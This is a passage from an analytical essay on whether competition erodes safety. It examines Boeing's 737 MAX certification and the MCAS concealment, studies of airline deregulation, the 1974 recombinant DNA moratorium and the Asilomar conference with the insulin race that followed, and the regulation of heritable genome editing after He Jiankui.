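Boeing also gave the FAA less reason to examine MCAS closely. In June 2013, Boeing staff decided to describe it as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed. In March 2016, hours after managers approved the more powerful version, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the flight crew manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. Because the manual omitted MCAS, most pilots flying the aircraft had never heard of it.

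The request came from Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot. In March 2017 he wrote of a possible simulator requirement, "Boeing will not allow that to happen." He later persuaded at least one foreign airline to do without simulator training, and boasted to a colleague about how much money he was saving Boeing. A jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in 2022.

### Five months between the crashes

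The Lion Air crash was a clearer warning than the Windsor incident, and the response was again mild. Within ten days, Boeing and the FAA each issued advice to pilots about false sensor readings. Neither named MCAS, although the FAA had included the name in a draft and then deleted it. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after they asked about it.

In December the FAA estimated that, without changes to MCAS, there would be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, with more than 2,900 deaths. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and said repeatedly that it did not have the data to justify grounding the aircraft.

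The estimate is bad, but less damning than it looks. If the fleet flew for 30 to 45 years, 15 crashes would average one every two or three years, so officials could have believed that a few months would probably pass without one. But it is unclear whether senior officials considered the probability at all. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff a year later that he was not familiar with the details of the analysis.

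In January 2019 Boeing was still trying to keep training to a minimum, and proposed that pilots should only have to read printed material about MCAS. The FAA warned on 1 March that this might not be enough, and the Ethiopian aircraft crashed nine days later. China, the European Union, Canada and others grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March. The US grounding lasted until November 2020.

All the regulators had seen the same two crashes, but those abroad, which had not certified the MAX on the basis of Boeing's own checks, acted first. An airliner sold around the world needs approval from several regulators, and this time the others made up for the slowness of the main one, though only after the second crash.

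### How much the committee blamed on competition

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, often in prosecutorial language, but they drew on an estimated 600,000 pages of records. The report groups its findings under five themes, and only one is about competition.

| What the committee blames | Examples it gives | Connection with Airbus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pressure over cost and schedule | Fewer hours of testing, a countdown clock in the managers' conference room | Direct, since the committee names the A320neo as the source |
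| Wrong assumptions | Reliance on one sensor, and on pilots to cope with a system they did not know about | Weak |
| Concealment | The ten-second test, the dead alert, the missing pages in the manual | Partial, because avoiding simulator training helped sales |
| Conflicts of interest | Authorised representatives who did not report to the FAA | Indirect |
| Boeing's influence over the FAA | FAA managers who overruled their own experts, including on the 787 | Indirect |

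The evidence of pressure is fairly strong. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from testing of the MAX's electronics and considered cutting another 11,000 from flight-test support and simulator work. In 2013 managers rejected an engineer's request for a second, computed measure of airspeed because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training for pilots.

In 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the 737 factory, wrote to the programme's general manager that "all my internal warning bells are going off". When Pierson told the manager that the military would stop production over such problems, the manager allegedly replied that the military "is not a profit-making organization". But Pierson was worried about the quality of work in the factory, while the committee attributes the crashes mainly to MCAS.

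Rivalry explains Boeing's goal of limiting pilot training better than it explains the faulty design. Without Airbus, Southwest could hardly have demanded $1 million per aircraft, and Boeing would have had less reason to present MCAS as an existing function. But every MAX already carried two sensors, and using both would not have required a new aircraft or years of delay. A system that shut down when the sensors disagreed might, however, have needed its own alert and more training. Engineers seem to have sincerely believed that pilots would cope, and a company with no rival could have made the same mistake.

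When he released the report, the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, named a second motive, describing Boeing as "under pressure to compete with Airbus and deliver profits for Wall Street" (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). Pressure to deliver profits is different from pressure to compete. From 2013 to 2019 Boeing paid its shareholders $60.5 billion in dividends and share buybacks, more than 150 times the most it could have owed Southwest. Boeing had heavy losses on the 787 to recover, but it could have afforded simulator training many times over. It was protecting its profits, and nothing in the committee's findings suggests that its survival depended on the shortcut.

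Airbus was competing with Boeing using the same kind of aircraft, and the A320neo has had no comparable pair of crashes. This single comparison is weak evidence, especially since Airbus had a head start and an airframe about twenty years younger, but it does count against the idea that the rivalry alone made the 737 MAX crashes inevitable.

### Limits and lawsuits since

In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died, but the FAA responded far more firmly than it had in 2018. It capped MAX production at 38 a month until October 2025, when it allowed 42. It approved 47 in May 2026 (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026, *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow*).

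The cap applied to Boeing but not to Airbus. A regulator therefore held one competitor back for more than two years at a real cost in sales, which is good evidence for the choice account. Boeing's own production capacity has since become the tighter limit. Airways Magazine's *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* reports that the company has been slow to stabilize production at 47 aircraft a month because it cannot make wings fast enough. CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* reports that Boeing still hopes to reach that higher rate in 2027.

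Boeing had planned to introduce the repaired sensor alert with the MAX 10 in 2020, but the aircraft was still waiting for certification in the autumn of 2026. Ostrower reported then, in *Boeing and FAA hold final meeting to clear 737 Max 10*, that approval might be only a week away.

Boeing has avoided a criminal trial. The Justice Department charged it in 2021 with conspiring to defraud the FAA, but agreed to defer the case and later decided to drop it. In November 2025 a judge dismissed the charge at the department's request, though he made clear that he disagreed (Wicho, 2025, *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*). A $444.5 million fund for the estates of the 346 victims was about to begin payments in September 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*). That is about $1.3 million for each person killed.

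Civil juries can award much more. An Illinois jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer who died on the Ethiopian flight (Law360, *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*). If every victim's family received that much, the total would be about $10 billion, roughly what a completely new aircraft would have cost to develop in 2011. Many families settled privately, so outsiders can't calculate the actual total.

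Airlines and investors have also sued Boeing. Subsidiaries of Norwegian Air say that Boeing won their order by overstating the MAX's safety, and Law360's *Norwegian Air Affiliates Seek Boeing Exec Depo In 737 Case* describes their attempt to question a former executive. In July 2026, an appeals court ruled that shareholders who accused the company of putting profit before safety could not proceed as a class, according to Reuters' *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout* (2026).

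### The record of the whole industry

The DC-10 and the MAX are famous partly because such failures are rare. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that airlines worldwide had one passenger death for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977. The rate fell to one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, about 39 times lower, even though that period includes both MAX crashes. For US airlines the risk is now below one in 98 million, according to the University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025).

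Better engines, navigation and training account for much of the decline in accidents, so the trend alone cannot show that competition is harmless. A change in American law allows a better test. Until 1978 the federal government controlled the fares and routes of airlines flying between states, which kept competition mild. Congress then removed most of those controls. If competitive pressure makes airlines careless, accidents should have become more frequent afterward, or at least have declined more slowly.

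*Financial Influences on Airline Safety* (Rose, 1987) found no decline in safety after deregulation and weak evidence that the accident rate had improved on its earlier trend. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) examined 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and again found no increase in risk after 1978. In one version of the analysis, the accident rate fell by about 7 per cent a year, or almost nine-tenths over the whole period.

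This is the best evidence in aviation against a race to the bottom, but it is limited because Congress had deregulated only fares and routes. The FAA still certified aircraft, licensed pilots and inspected maintenance. The result therefore shows that airlines could compete much harder on price without becoming more dangerous while a regulator oversaw safety, but not what they would have done without one.

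Rose mainly asked whether less profitable airlines have more accidents. The 1990 study compares each airline's accidents with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs) in the previous year. Using the previous year's margin matters because an accident itself reduces profits. Rose also allowed for flight length, the airline's experience, its share of foreign flights, the harsh conditions in Alaska, and changes over time that affected every airline.

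An increase of 7.6 percentage points in the margin was associated with 7.4 per cent fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is just short of statistical significance at the usual level. The relationship is stronger when Rose compares each airline only with itself in other years, which makes it less likely that good management explains both the profits and the safety.

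The effect seems to come mainly from smaller airlines. Rose found no clear connection between profit and accidents for the largest airlines, though accidents are so rare that the data cannot rule out the same effect for airlines of every size. Reports of less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986 show a sharper difference between small and large airlines. Among small airlines, one extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4 to 8 per cent fewer reported incidents, while large airlines reported more incidents when they earned more. Incident reports are weaker evidence than accidents because careful airlines may report more of their incidents.

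According to BYU, some other researchers found that safety improved as profits rose, while others found that it declined. BYU researcher Peter Madsen argues that the relationship is not a straight line. Even if Rose is right, lack of money is different from competitive pressure, since a recession or expensive fuel can also make an airline poor. Boeing, which was giving billions of dollars a year to its shareholders, also does not resemble the struggling small airlines in Rose's data.

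Will Hunt, a graduate researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed experts across the aviation industry for *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020). He found limited evidence that competition was driving a race to the bottom in aviation AI and some evidence of a long, slow race to the top, according to the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, which published the study. In Gupta's (2020) summary, the study recommends that companies use AI first for tasks such as predicting maintenance, planning routes and supporting decisions, and only later for flight control.

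Interviews with people in an industry are weak evidence, because few would describe their own employer as reckless. Companies also had little to race over while AI was not used in flight controls. Still, the finding is consistent with Rose's. Strict certification reduces the reward for being early, since a company that finishes its software first may only wait longer for approval.

MCAS shows how a company can get around that restraint. It was a simple automatic rule, not the kind of AI Hunt studied, but it could move a flight control without pilot input. Neither Boeing nor the FAA classified it as critical to safety, and Boeing called it part of an older system. As a result, it did not receive the scrutiny that Hunt's interviewees would have expected for new flight software.

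### Why safety usually pays, and why it failed twice

An airliner crash is hard to hide. It kills many people at once, investigators publish the cause, and newspapers name the aircraft. Rose points out that passengers have reason to demand lower fares from a dangerous airline, employees to demand higher wages, and insurers to charge higher premiums. Companies must also compensate victims. Aviation therefore meets more of the conditions under which competition supports safety than most industries do.

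Those incentives are weaker than they appear. Stamolampros notes from earlier research that an accident costs the airline much less than it costs society. Airlines hardly ever advertise that they are safer than their rivals, and Ian Savage, an economist at Northwestern University, argues that market failures lead the main airlines to offer much the same level of safety. Passengers cannot inspect an aircraft, so most rely on the regulator to have done it, and the other incentives therefore depend on certification.

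The industry also learns from mistakes that don't kill anyone. Anyone working in American aviation can report a problem anonymously and without punishment, and analysts search the combined reports for patterns that might lead to an accident. An airline can learn from a rival's near miss and has little to lose by sharing its own. Competing firms rarely share information like this, and the sharing probably accounts for part of the fall in accidents.

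In both failures, people had the necessary information, but it did not reach anyone who would act on it. Applegate's memo never left Convair, and Boeing did not share the result of the ten-second test. The Lion Air captain left out of his log the one detail that might have saved the next crew. Fear of liability can stop people from passing on warnings, as it did at Convair, because a written warning is also evidence in court and an admission of who should pay.

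Market punishment also came too late to affect the decisions. Boeing's staff chose how to describe MCAS in 2013, and the first crash was in 2018. The saving on training was certain and would come with every delivery, whereas a crash seemed very unlikely to people who trusted pilots to react within four seconds.

Certification should have caught the faults that the market missed. The FAA did not know enough about MCAS to object before the Lion Air crash. After that crash, as after the DC-10 accident over Windsor, it knew of the fault but did not order a repair or ground the aircraft. Either order would have been expensive for one manufacturer while its competitor went on selling. The FAA had the power to impose that cost, but in each case used it only after the second aircraft had crashed.

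## Recombinant DNA: the 1974 moratorium and the race to make insulin

In July 1974, eleven American biologists asked scientists everywhere to observe a moratorium, or temporary halt, on certain genetic experiments, although the experiments had not hurt anyone. The group included the two scientists who had pioneered the technique behind them. One of them, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), co-founded a company two years later to profit from the technique. The same small field went from voluntary restraint to a commercial race within a few years.

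### Moving genes between species

A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually carries the instructions for making a particular protein. In 1972 Boyer's laboratory isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA at a specific sequence and leaves "sticky" ends, which attach to any other DNA cut by the same enzyme. A researcher can use the enzyme to open a plasmid, a small ring of DNA found in bacteria, and insert a gene from another species. Biologists call the joined DNA recombinant DNA. The plasmid then serves as a vector, which carries the foreign gene into a bacterium. The bacterium copies the gene whenever it divides and may also make the protein. Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford University demonstrated the method in 1973.

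The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria. Biologists feared that an escaped microbe might spread antibiotic resistance or carry genes from a cancer-causing virus.

Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, had already faced this objection in 1971. He planned to join bacterial DNA to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and put the result into *E. coli*. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned him with concerns, and Berg asked colleagues for their opinions and postponed the *E. coli* step, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Donald Fredrickson later directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, when it wrote the rules for this work.

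The technique advanced despite Berg's restraint. Janet Mertz, the student who had hoped to put SV40 into bacteria, could not do so because of the hazard. But in 1973 another of Berg's students, John Morrow, worked with Cohen and Boyer to put toad genes into *E. coli*. Toad DNA was less alarming than a tumour virus, so Morrow was not simply doing what Berg had declined to do. Yi (2025) argues in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that this experiment intensified the tension between safety and commerce.

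Informal precautions were also unreliable. In 1971 James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, pressed a young NIH virologist, Andrew Lewis, for samples of hybrid viruses that Lewis thought might be dangerous. Lewis sent them, then persuaded the NIH to make later recipients sign an agreement on precautions. Fredrickson reports that some researchers did not follow it.

### The letter of July 1974

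At a conference in June 1973, Boyer described what the new enzyme could do, and the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger. The academy turned to Berg, whose committee published its answer as a letter in *Science* on 26 July 1974. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA. The letter asked researchers only to think carefully before using other animal DNA.

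The signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists might have to abandon worthwhile experiments. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama pledged to stop work already under way on new plasmids. Irving Johnson of the drug company Eli Lilly later wrote that the company halted its work until after the conference that followed. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* states that the moratorium was "universally observed". This is hard to verify because nobody inspected laboratories, but competing scientists do seem to have held back without any law requiring it.

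Several things made this easier. The field was small, its leaders had signed, and a scientist who stopped could expect rivals to stop too. The halt was also narrow and lasted only seven months. *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* (Stern, 1995) describes a two-year pause in recombinant DNA research because it counts the time until the NIH issued its rules in 1976. Biologists also had other important work to do, as they were making great progress in reading DNA sequences and building genes from chemicals.

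### Asilomar

About 150 scientists, roughly 60 of them from outside the United States, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without the detailed restrictions that one working group proposed. Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist and one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months.

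On the third evening, lawyers told the scientists that they could be liable for accidents and that the government would expect a say. One suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over their experiments. Fredrickson writes that this strengthened the scientists' resolve to reach their own agreement. Berg later acknowledged a similar motive, writing that scientists "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology" (quoted in *Trust in Science*). The restraint was therefore partly an attempt to avoid stricter control by others. Science for the People, a group of critics that included molecular biologists, argued in an open letter that the profession could not regulate itself wisely and that the public should take part.

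The next morning the participants voted overwhelmingly to resume work with safeguards. Four or five opposed the final statement, including Watson and Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter. Cohen objected to approving a text whose final wording he had not seen.

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution, matched to the estimated danger. For minimal risk, researchers needed little more than laboratory coats and a ban on eating at the bench. For high risk, they needed airlocks, showers, and equipment to treat air and waste before it left the building. At the higher levels, they also had to use weakened bacteria and vectors that were unlikely to survive outside a laboratory. The statement deferred some experiments, including those with toxin genes or highly dangerous microbes, and those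 using more than 10 litres of culture to make potentially harmful products.

The participants at Asilomar wanted these limits to be strictest at the start, when they knew least, and to be adjusted as they learned more. Relaxing the limits later therefore did not in itself go against their intentions.

### The NIH rules and their reach

The NIH adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules the next day, and issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, explains how they worked. The guidelines assigned each permitted experiment with *E. coli* a physical containment level, from P1 for ordinary good practice to P4 for a sealed building, and a biological containment level, from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, tests had to show that no more than about one in 100 million of the weakened microbes would keep the foreign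 gene alive outside special laboratory conditions. The NIH's director had to certify each EK2 or EK3 combination of host and vector before use.

Experiments with natural human DNA faced the strictest physical containment rules. Biologists thought DNA from humans and other warm-blooded animals was most likely to contain hidden viruses able to infect people. Stern writes that researchers needed a P4 laboratory to copy a natural human gene, and that nearly all of these laboratories belonged to military germ-warfare centres.

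The guidelines were not law. The NIH (1976) applied them to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors, and said only that it expected others to adopt them. Johnson (1982) reported to Congress in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that other federal agencies soon required the researchers they funded to comply, and that most companies agreed to do so voluntarily. University scientists who violated the guidelines could lose federal funding, but privately funded companies faced no federal penalty.

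For a time Congress seemed certain to change this. According to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, members introduced sixteen bills within a few years, but none passed. Some local governments did act. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard, imposed its own moratorium and lifted it early in 1977.

### The vector at San Francisco

Insulin was an attractive target because diabetics depended on hormone extracted from pigs and cattle, and the human gene was short enough to work with. Genentech's *Cloning Insulin* reports that Eli Lilly, the main American producer, signed contracts with competing groups, and calls the contest a "high-stakes, high-pressure race".

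A UCSF group led by William Rutter and Howard Goodman had the first success. They collected messenger RNA, the working copy that a cell makes of a gene, from rat pancreases and used an enzyme to copy it back into DNA. Early in 1977, Axel Ullrich, a researcher in Goodman's laboratory, used a vector called pBR322 to put the rat insulin gene into bacteria. An NIH committee had approved pBR322, but the NIH director had not yet certified it.

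The group learned of the violation on 1 March. Rutter discussed it with a senior NIH official and recommended destroying the bacteria, and Ullrich destroyed them on 19 March. After the NIH certified another vector on 18 April, Ullrich repeated the experiment. The laboratory heads announced the result at a press conference on 23 May without mentioning the earlier attempt.

That autumn the violation became public. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists were asking how the Californians had worked so quickly under the rules, while a Harvard group was taking much longer on similar experiments. Cook-Deegan calls the violation inadvertent, and Stern finds it unclear whether Ullrich knew he was breaking a rule. Cook-Deegan also notes that the certified replacement was less safe than pBR322, so the episode is poor evidence that rivalry made the work more dangerous.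 The group gave up a valuable result and lost weeks to a competitor. Its silence at the press conference is harder to excuse, because informal rules depend on scientists reporting their mistakes.

### Synthetic genes and a trip to Porton Down

Boyer and Robert Swanson, a venture capitalist, founded Genentech in 1976, shortly before the NIH issued its guidelines. The company paid Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura at City of Hope, a medical centre near Los Angeles, to build genes from chemicals instead of copying them from human cells. An earlier team had needed nine years to make one gene this way, but Itakura could make a small one in weeks. The scientists practised on somatostatin, a human hormone simpler than insulin, and had bacteria making it by August 1977.

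Using synthetic genes also freed Genentech from the strictest limits. Its rivals needed P4 laboratories to work with human DNA, while Genentech's scientists could work in a leased warehouse in South San Francisco.

There was a good safety reason for treating synthetic DNA differently. The main worry about natural human DNA was that it might contain an unknown virus, whereas a synthetic gene contains only the sequence a chemist has chosen. The Asilomar statement had already allowed known, harmless pieces of purified DNA at its low-risk level. The rules gave competitors a commercial reason to prefer a method that avoided the feared hazard, but they were not the original reason for choosing synthetic DNA, because Riggs and Itakura had begun building genes before Genentech paid them.

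Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard, which was copying natural genes, got bacteria to make rat insulin in 1978. To repeat this with the human gene, the group needed a P4 laboratory. Biogen, a new company that Gilbert advised, paid for four researchers to spend a month at Porton Down, a British military research centre. Their genetic material had become contaminated while they were preparing for the trip, and they found out too late to start again. Ullrich, now funded by Lilly, went to a Lilly facility in France, where the containment rules were slightly looser, but his material was also contaminated.

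Swanson meanwhile sent Genentech's two staff scientists to City of Hope. One recalled him telling them, "Don't come back until it's done". On 24 August 1978 the team produced human insulin. Bacteria made the hormone's two chains separately, and the researchers then joined them.

The rules slowed Genentech's rivals, but they may not have decided the winner. Stern concludes that Ullrich would not have finished first even if the French trip had succeeded. Gilbert's group might have finished at about the same time as Genentech, but it would still have been much further from a product. In The Harvard Crimson's *A Scientific Race* (1978), Gilbert dismissed Genentech's method as inefficient and suited only to small genes.

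Stern also thinks the word "race" exaggerates how alike the competitors were. Genentech had little income and needed a product. The university laboratories also had students to train and scientific questions to answer, and could still gain from finishing second. Harvard's work on rat insulin produced an influential paper and a broad patent. Being first mattered much more to Genentech, which won its contract with Lilly soon after the successful experiment.

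Harvard's trip is good evidence that researchers can follow rules despite strong rivalry. Gilbert's group accepted the disadvantages of working abroad for a month instead of doing a forbidden experiment at home, even though a private company was funding the work. Fear of losing NIH grants for the laboratory's other work probably helped, as did the publicity over UCSF's violation the year before.

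Lilly then had to scale up production. *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (1983) reports that the company began this work before any federal guidelines for large-scale work existed. The Food and Drug Administration approved the product, Humulin, in October 1982 (JDRF's *Genetically Engineered Human Insulin Created*). Long experience with animal insulin made the review easier. Approval came eight years after the moratorium letter, so a seven-month pause can account for only a small part of the wait. Most diabetics already had a treatment that worked, which also limited the harm that caution could do.

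### Why did the NIH relax the rules?

By the time Humulin reached patients, the NIH had removed most of the restrictions on ordinary laboratory work. Johnson's chronology gives the main steps:

| Date | Change |
| --- | --- |
| December 1978 | Revised guidelines, with a procedure for further changes |
| January 1980 | Weaker containment for many experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the strain used in about 80 per cent of studies |
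| November 1980 | Weaker containment for more hosts, and less reporting to the NIH |
| July 1981 | Exemption for research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | Simpler guidelines, still compulsory for institutions with NIH money |

Berg and other participants say that new evidence showed the risks were small. Much of this evidence concerned K-12, which laboratories had grown since the 1920s and which does not normally settle in the human gut. Two British scientists had told the Asilomar conference that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. In 1977 experts meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, dismissed the idea that researchers might accidentally turn K-12 into a serious epidemic threat.

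Susan Wright, a historian of science at the University of Michigan, disputes this explanation in her book *Molecular Politics* and a later essay, *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*. She argues that much scientific uncertainty remained when governments dismantled the controls, so the evidence alone cannot explain their decisions. She stresses commercial interests and the fear of falling behind other countries. Most of the relaxation came between 1979 and 1982, a period her book calls the "Cloning Gold Rush".

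The dates give each side some support. The NIH published its first proposed revision in September 1977, soon after Falmouth and almost a year before anyone made human insulin in bacteria. That favours the participants, although businesses were already interested. Park and Thacher (1977) noted in *Dealing With Experts* that molecular biologists were being invited to brief Wall Street. But the NIH did not publish its plan for a risk-assessment programme until April 1979, just over three months after the first relaxation took effect. The Asilomar statement had asked for such research as a high priority, so this order favours Wright.

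Academic scientists also wanted fewer restrictions for their own reasons. In 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Allan Campbell of Stanford proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code without penalties. The NIH's advisory committee instead voted 17 to 3 to keep them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding. Universities had more to gain from the proposal than companies did, because the guidelines had never legally bound companies.

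To separate the explanations, a historian would need to know what changed the minds of officials and committee members. Minutes and letters could show whether they were responding to new experiments or to warnings about foreign competitors. The order in which they relaxed the rules could help too. K-12 is little help because it was both the best-studied host and the most useful one. If the committee relaxed the rules sooner for poorly studied hosts with high commercial value than for well-studied hosts with little, that would support Wright's explanation. The opposite order would support Berg's.

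Comparing countries is another possible test. Wright compares the United States with Britain, but both had industries to protect. A more revealing case would be a country with no such industry that relaxed its rules at the same time, after considering the same evidence.

Fredrickson wrote in 1991 that none of the hazards debated at Asilomar had appeared. This suggests that the NIH was right to relax the rules, but officials in 1978 could not have known that, so the later safety record cannot settle the dispute. On the available evidence, the findings about K-12 are enough to explain why the NIH began relaxing the rules, and competition may well explain why it went so far so quickly.

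### The view from 2025

For Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary, several historians looked beyond the four-day conference. In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Scheffler (2025) studied the Boston area, where local governments wrote their own rules after the controversy. He concludes that these events enabled the commercial biotechnology industry to operate there rather than hindering it. The area now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would have attracted companies anyway, so the cluster does not prove that the rules helped, but the rules clearly did not drive the industry away.

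*Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) gives the European Molecular Biology Organization, a scientific body that advised governments, much of the credit for guidelines in both Europe and the United States. A voluntary rule spreads abroad more easily when scientists already have an international organisation to promote it.

The conference also left out much of what worried the public. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* reports that many people saw recombinant DNA as a step towards redesigning human beings, and quotes a 1975 *New York Times* article that mentioned "armies of obedient slaves". The Asilomar statement dealt only with the escape of dangerous organisms. Even so, some of the same scientists later cited the conference as a precedent when they called for restraint in editing human embryos.

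*Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) compares the Asilomar conference with the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force a month later. Individual scientists organised the conference, while states negotiated the convention. In June 1982, the NIH's committee considered amending its guidelines to ban the use of recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons. It decided against the ban because the convention already prohibited such weapons.

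## Heritable genome editing: a limit that one scientist broke

The worry with editing human embryos is that a child will carry the altered DNA and could pass it on, whereas the worry at Asilomar was an escaped microbe. Zou, Li and Tao (2025), in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, use the term heritable genome editing only for placing an altered embryo in a uterus to start a pregnancy. Some countries let scientists edit embryos in the laboratory as long as nobody implants them. Doctors also edit patients' non-reproductive cells, and the patients' children do not inherit those changes. In December 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first such treatment made with CRISPR, the best-known editing tool, for sickle cell disease.

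### The risks, and who would benefit

CRISPR cuts DNA at a chosen point and relies on the cell to repair the cut. It sometimes cuts in the wrong place, and the cell sometimes repairs the cut incorrectly or loses a whole chromosome. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) mentions a 2020 study in which nearly nine in ten cells showed signs of edits in the wrong place. Newer tools that avoid cutting both strands of DNA are more accurate. In a recent test of one of these tools on non-reproductive cells, fewer than one edit in 500 added or deleted DNA by mistake.

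Greater accuracy does not remove a second problem, mosaicism, in which editing changes some of an embryo's cells but not others, or changes them in different ways. Clinicians can safely remove only a few cells for testing before implantation, so they may test correctly edited cells and miss errors in others, which the child's descendants could inherit. A 2020 report by the American academies of science and medicine and Britain's Royal Society found it "difficult to envision" a method that could check every cell.

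Few couples have a medical reason to take these risks. Most of those who might pass on a serious disease can have several embryos tested and a healthy one implanted. Editing would help mainly where every embryo would inherit the disease, for example because both parents have two faulty copies of the same gene. A 2019 analysis of 19 disorders put the number of such births in the United States at fewer than a dozen a year. The academies estimated that there might be 200 such couples with the blood disorder beta thalassaemia in India, and perhaps thousands with sickle cell disease in sub-Saharan Africa.

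### Summits, bans and a budget clause

Scientists have set limits of their own. In 2015 the organisers of the first International Summit on Human Genome Editing, who included members of the American, British and Chinese academies, said it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with clinical use until researchers had resolved the safety issues and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs* quotes their statement.

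The organisers of the second summit, in 2018, still thought the risks too great for clinical trials, but wanted to define "a rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards them. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted". The third summit's organisers repeated in 2023 that nobody had established its safety and that the public debate was unfinished. Scientists have therefore ruled out heritable editing only until certain conditions are met, and someone who believes they have been met can claim to be following the rule.

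National laws are firmer. Zou and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 96 countries that found none allowed heritable editing and 70 had clear policies against it. No comprehensive treaty backs these policies, according to *Technology-responsive regulation for genome editing*. The World Health Organization proposed a governance framework in 2021 and planned to review it after three years, but had published no review by the end of 2025, according to *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework*.

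The American ban on starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo is a clause of about 100 words in the federal budget, known as the Aderholt Amendment. It stops the FDA from considering proposals for clinical studies with edited embryos, and nobody may run such a study without the FDA's permission. The ban lasts only as long as Congress keeps renewing the clause, which it has done every year for about a decade.

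Private licensing terms also restrict heritable genome editing. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts, where scientists developed the more accurate editing tools, licenses them only to companies that agree not to use them to modify the human germline, meaning embryos, eggs or sperm.

### He Jiankui

In November 2018, just before the second summit, the biophysicist He Jiankui of the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen announced the birth of twin girls from embryos his team had edited with CRISPR. A third child was born later. The team had tried to disable CCR5, a gene that helps HIV enter cells, because the fathers had the virus.

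He Jiankui said he wanted to protect the children from HIV infection. HIV experts immediately replied that doctors already had ways to stop fathers from passing on the virus, as *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy* recounts. The children therefore bore the risks of editing for very little medical gain.

Ambition probably mattered more. *Making sense of it all* reports that He Jiankui talked of being the "world's first" and of "surpassing the West". In 2017 he appeared on Chinese state television with a gene-sequencing machine that supposedly outperformed Western ones. *People's Daily Online*, an official outlet, at first celebrated the births as "a historical breakthrough", then deleted the item as international condemnation spread. Being first and winning national prestige clearly appealed to him, but it is less clear that he was under competitive pressure,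 which would require a rival who might have got there first if he had waited. Other Chinese researchers had edited embryos in the laboratory since 2015, but had not used them to start pregnancies.

He Jiankui had ample public warning. Besides the 2015 summit statement, Chinese ethical guidelines had prohibited clinical trials of heritable editing since 2003. *Human genome editing* reports that the court that later convicted him found that he and two embryologists had knowingly broken Chinese regulations. The three also forged ethics documents, according to *Build-A-Baby* in Viterbi Conversations in Ethics. They offered the parents fertility treatment, care and allowances worth $40,000, which may have made the risks harder to weigh.

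Other scientists were in contact with He Jiankui, and *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy* notes that it remains unclear how much they supported him. If any of them knew what he planned, they could have alerted the authorities. A rule that relies on colleagues' disapproval is weak when those who know of a breach keep quiet.

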